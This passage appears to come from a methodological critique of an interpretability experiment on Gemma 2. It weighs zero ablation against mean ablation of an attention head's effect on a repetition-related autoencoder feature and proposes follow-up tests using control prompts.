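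The broad conflict appeared with three separately trained autoencoders, so it probably wasn't caused by chance in one training run. The 7% rise is less certain, since the researcher warns against relying on the exact effect sizes. The safest description is that the feature fell sharply under zero ablation and didn't fall under mean ablation, which is the first pattern in the table above.

Mean ablation may have missed a real connection. The researcher averaged head 3's output over the test prompts, all of which contain a repeated token. If the head sends the same "this token has occurred before" signal each time, the average preserves that signal. The feature would then stay active under mean ablation even if head 3 were its main source.

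Suppose head 3 contributes 10 to the feature on every test prompt and the other components together contribute 7.5. Zeroing the head lowers the feature by 57%, from 17.5 to 7.5, while mean ablation changes nothing. To find out what the 10 represents, the researcher could replace the head's output with its average over the control prompts, which don't contain the repetition.

| What head 3 contributes | Zero | Mean over test prompts | Mean over control prompts |
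|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on repeated text, 0 on controls | −57% | 0% | −57% |
| 10 on both | −57% | 0% | 0% |

In the first case, head 3 passes information about repetition to the feature, and the abandoned claim was largely right. In the second, the head contributes a constant unrelated to repetition. The average should come from the same position, the final A, because a head's typical output can differ between positions.

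A head whose output varies from prompt to prompt could still show no average effect, because the increases and decreases cancel if the response is linear. The response can't be perfectly linear everywhere, since ablating head 6 lowered another feature, F14740, by about 30% under both methods. The researcher should still report how much F15289 changes on individual prompts, as well as the average change.

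An off-distribution effect is also possible. Gemma 2 normalizes the combined output of a layer's attention heads before adding it to the residual stream, so zeroing one head can rescale the others. The autoencoder also keeps only the top 100 features, so if zeroing head 3 strengthens other features, F15289 could drop out of the top 100 and fall to zero without its own signal changing much. The researcher could check for these effects by holding the normalization fixed and measuring F15289 before applying the limit.

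Backups in the usual sense are a less likely explanation. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so only the layer's MLP and the normalization steps, not the other heads in layer 12, can respond to the loss of head 3 before the autoencoder reads the stream. Several heads could still have been sending redundant signals all along, and earlier layers could already have supplied much of the feature. But neither redundancy nor many small contributors would explain why zeroing head 3 alone had such a large effect.

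The most useful follow-up is therefore to replace head 3's output with its output on matched control prompts, either individually or averaged. If F15289 falls by about as much as it did under zero ablation, head 3 is a main source of the repetition signal. If it hardly changes, the researcher can remove the head's mean in small steps to see whether the 57% fall came from losing the head's constant contribution or from putting the model in an abnormal state. Resampling from other test prompts, the researcher's suggested next comparison, wouldn't settle whether head 3 is a main source of the signal, because those prompts contain repetition too.

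If head 3 does not carry the signal, a second experiment could test whether the layer's heads each contribute a little or are redundant. The researcher would insert control activations into the heads separately and then together. If the joint effect is close to the sum of the separate effects, the heads each contribute a little. If it is much larger, the heads are probably redundant. If even the joint effect is small, the feature's main source must lie in earlier layers or in the MLP.

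Confirming the link between head 3 and F15289 wouldn't show that head 3 is responsible for the model's ability to continue repeated sequences. Head 6 had a larger effect on accuracy. Ablating the five highest-scoring features lowered accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points, and ablating the top 50 lowered it by 10.1, so F15289 is one part of a signal spread across many features. The experiment covers only one layer of one model, on artificial sequences, and can't show how often the two methods conflict this way elsewhere.
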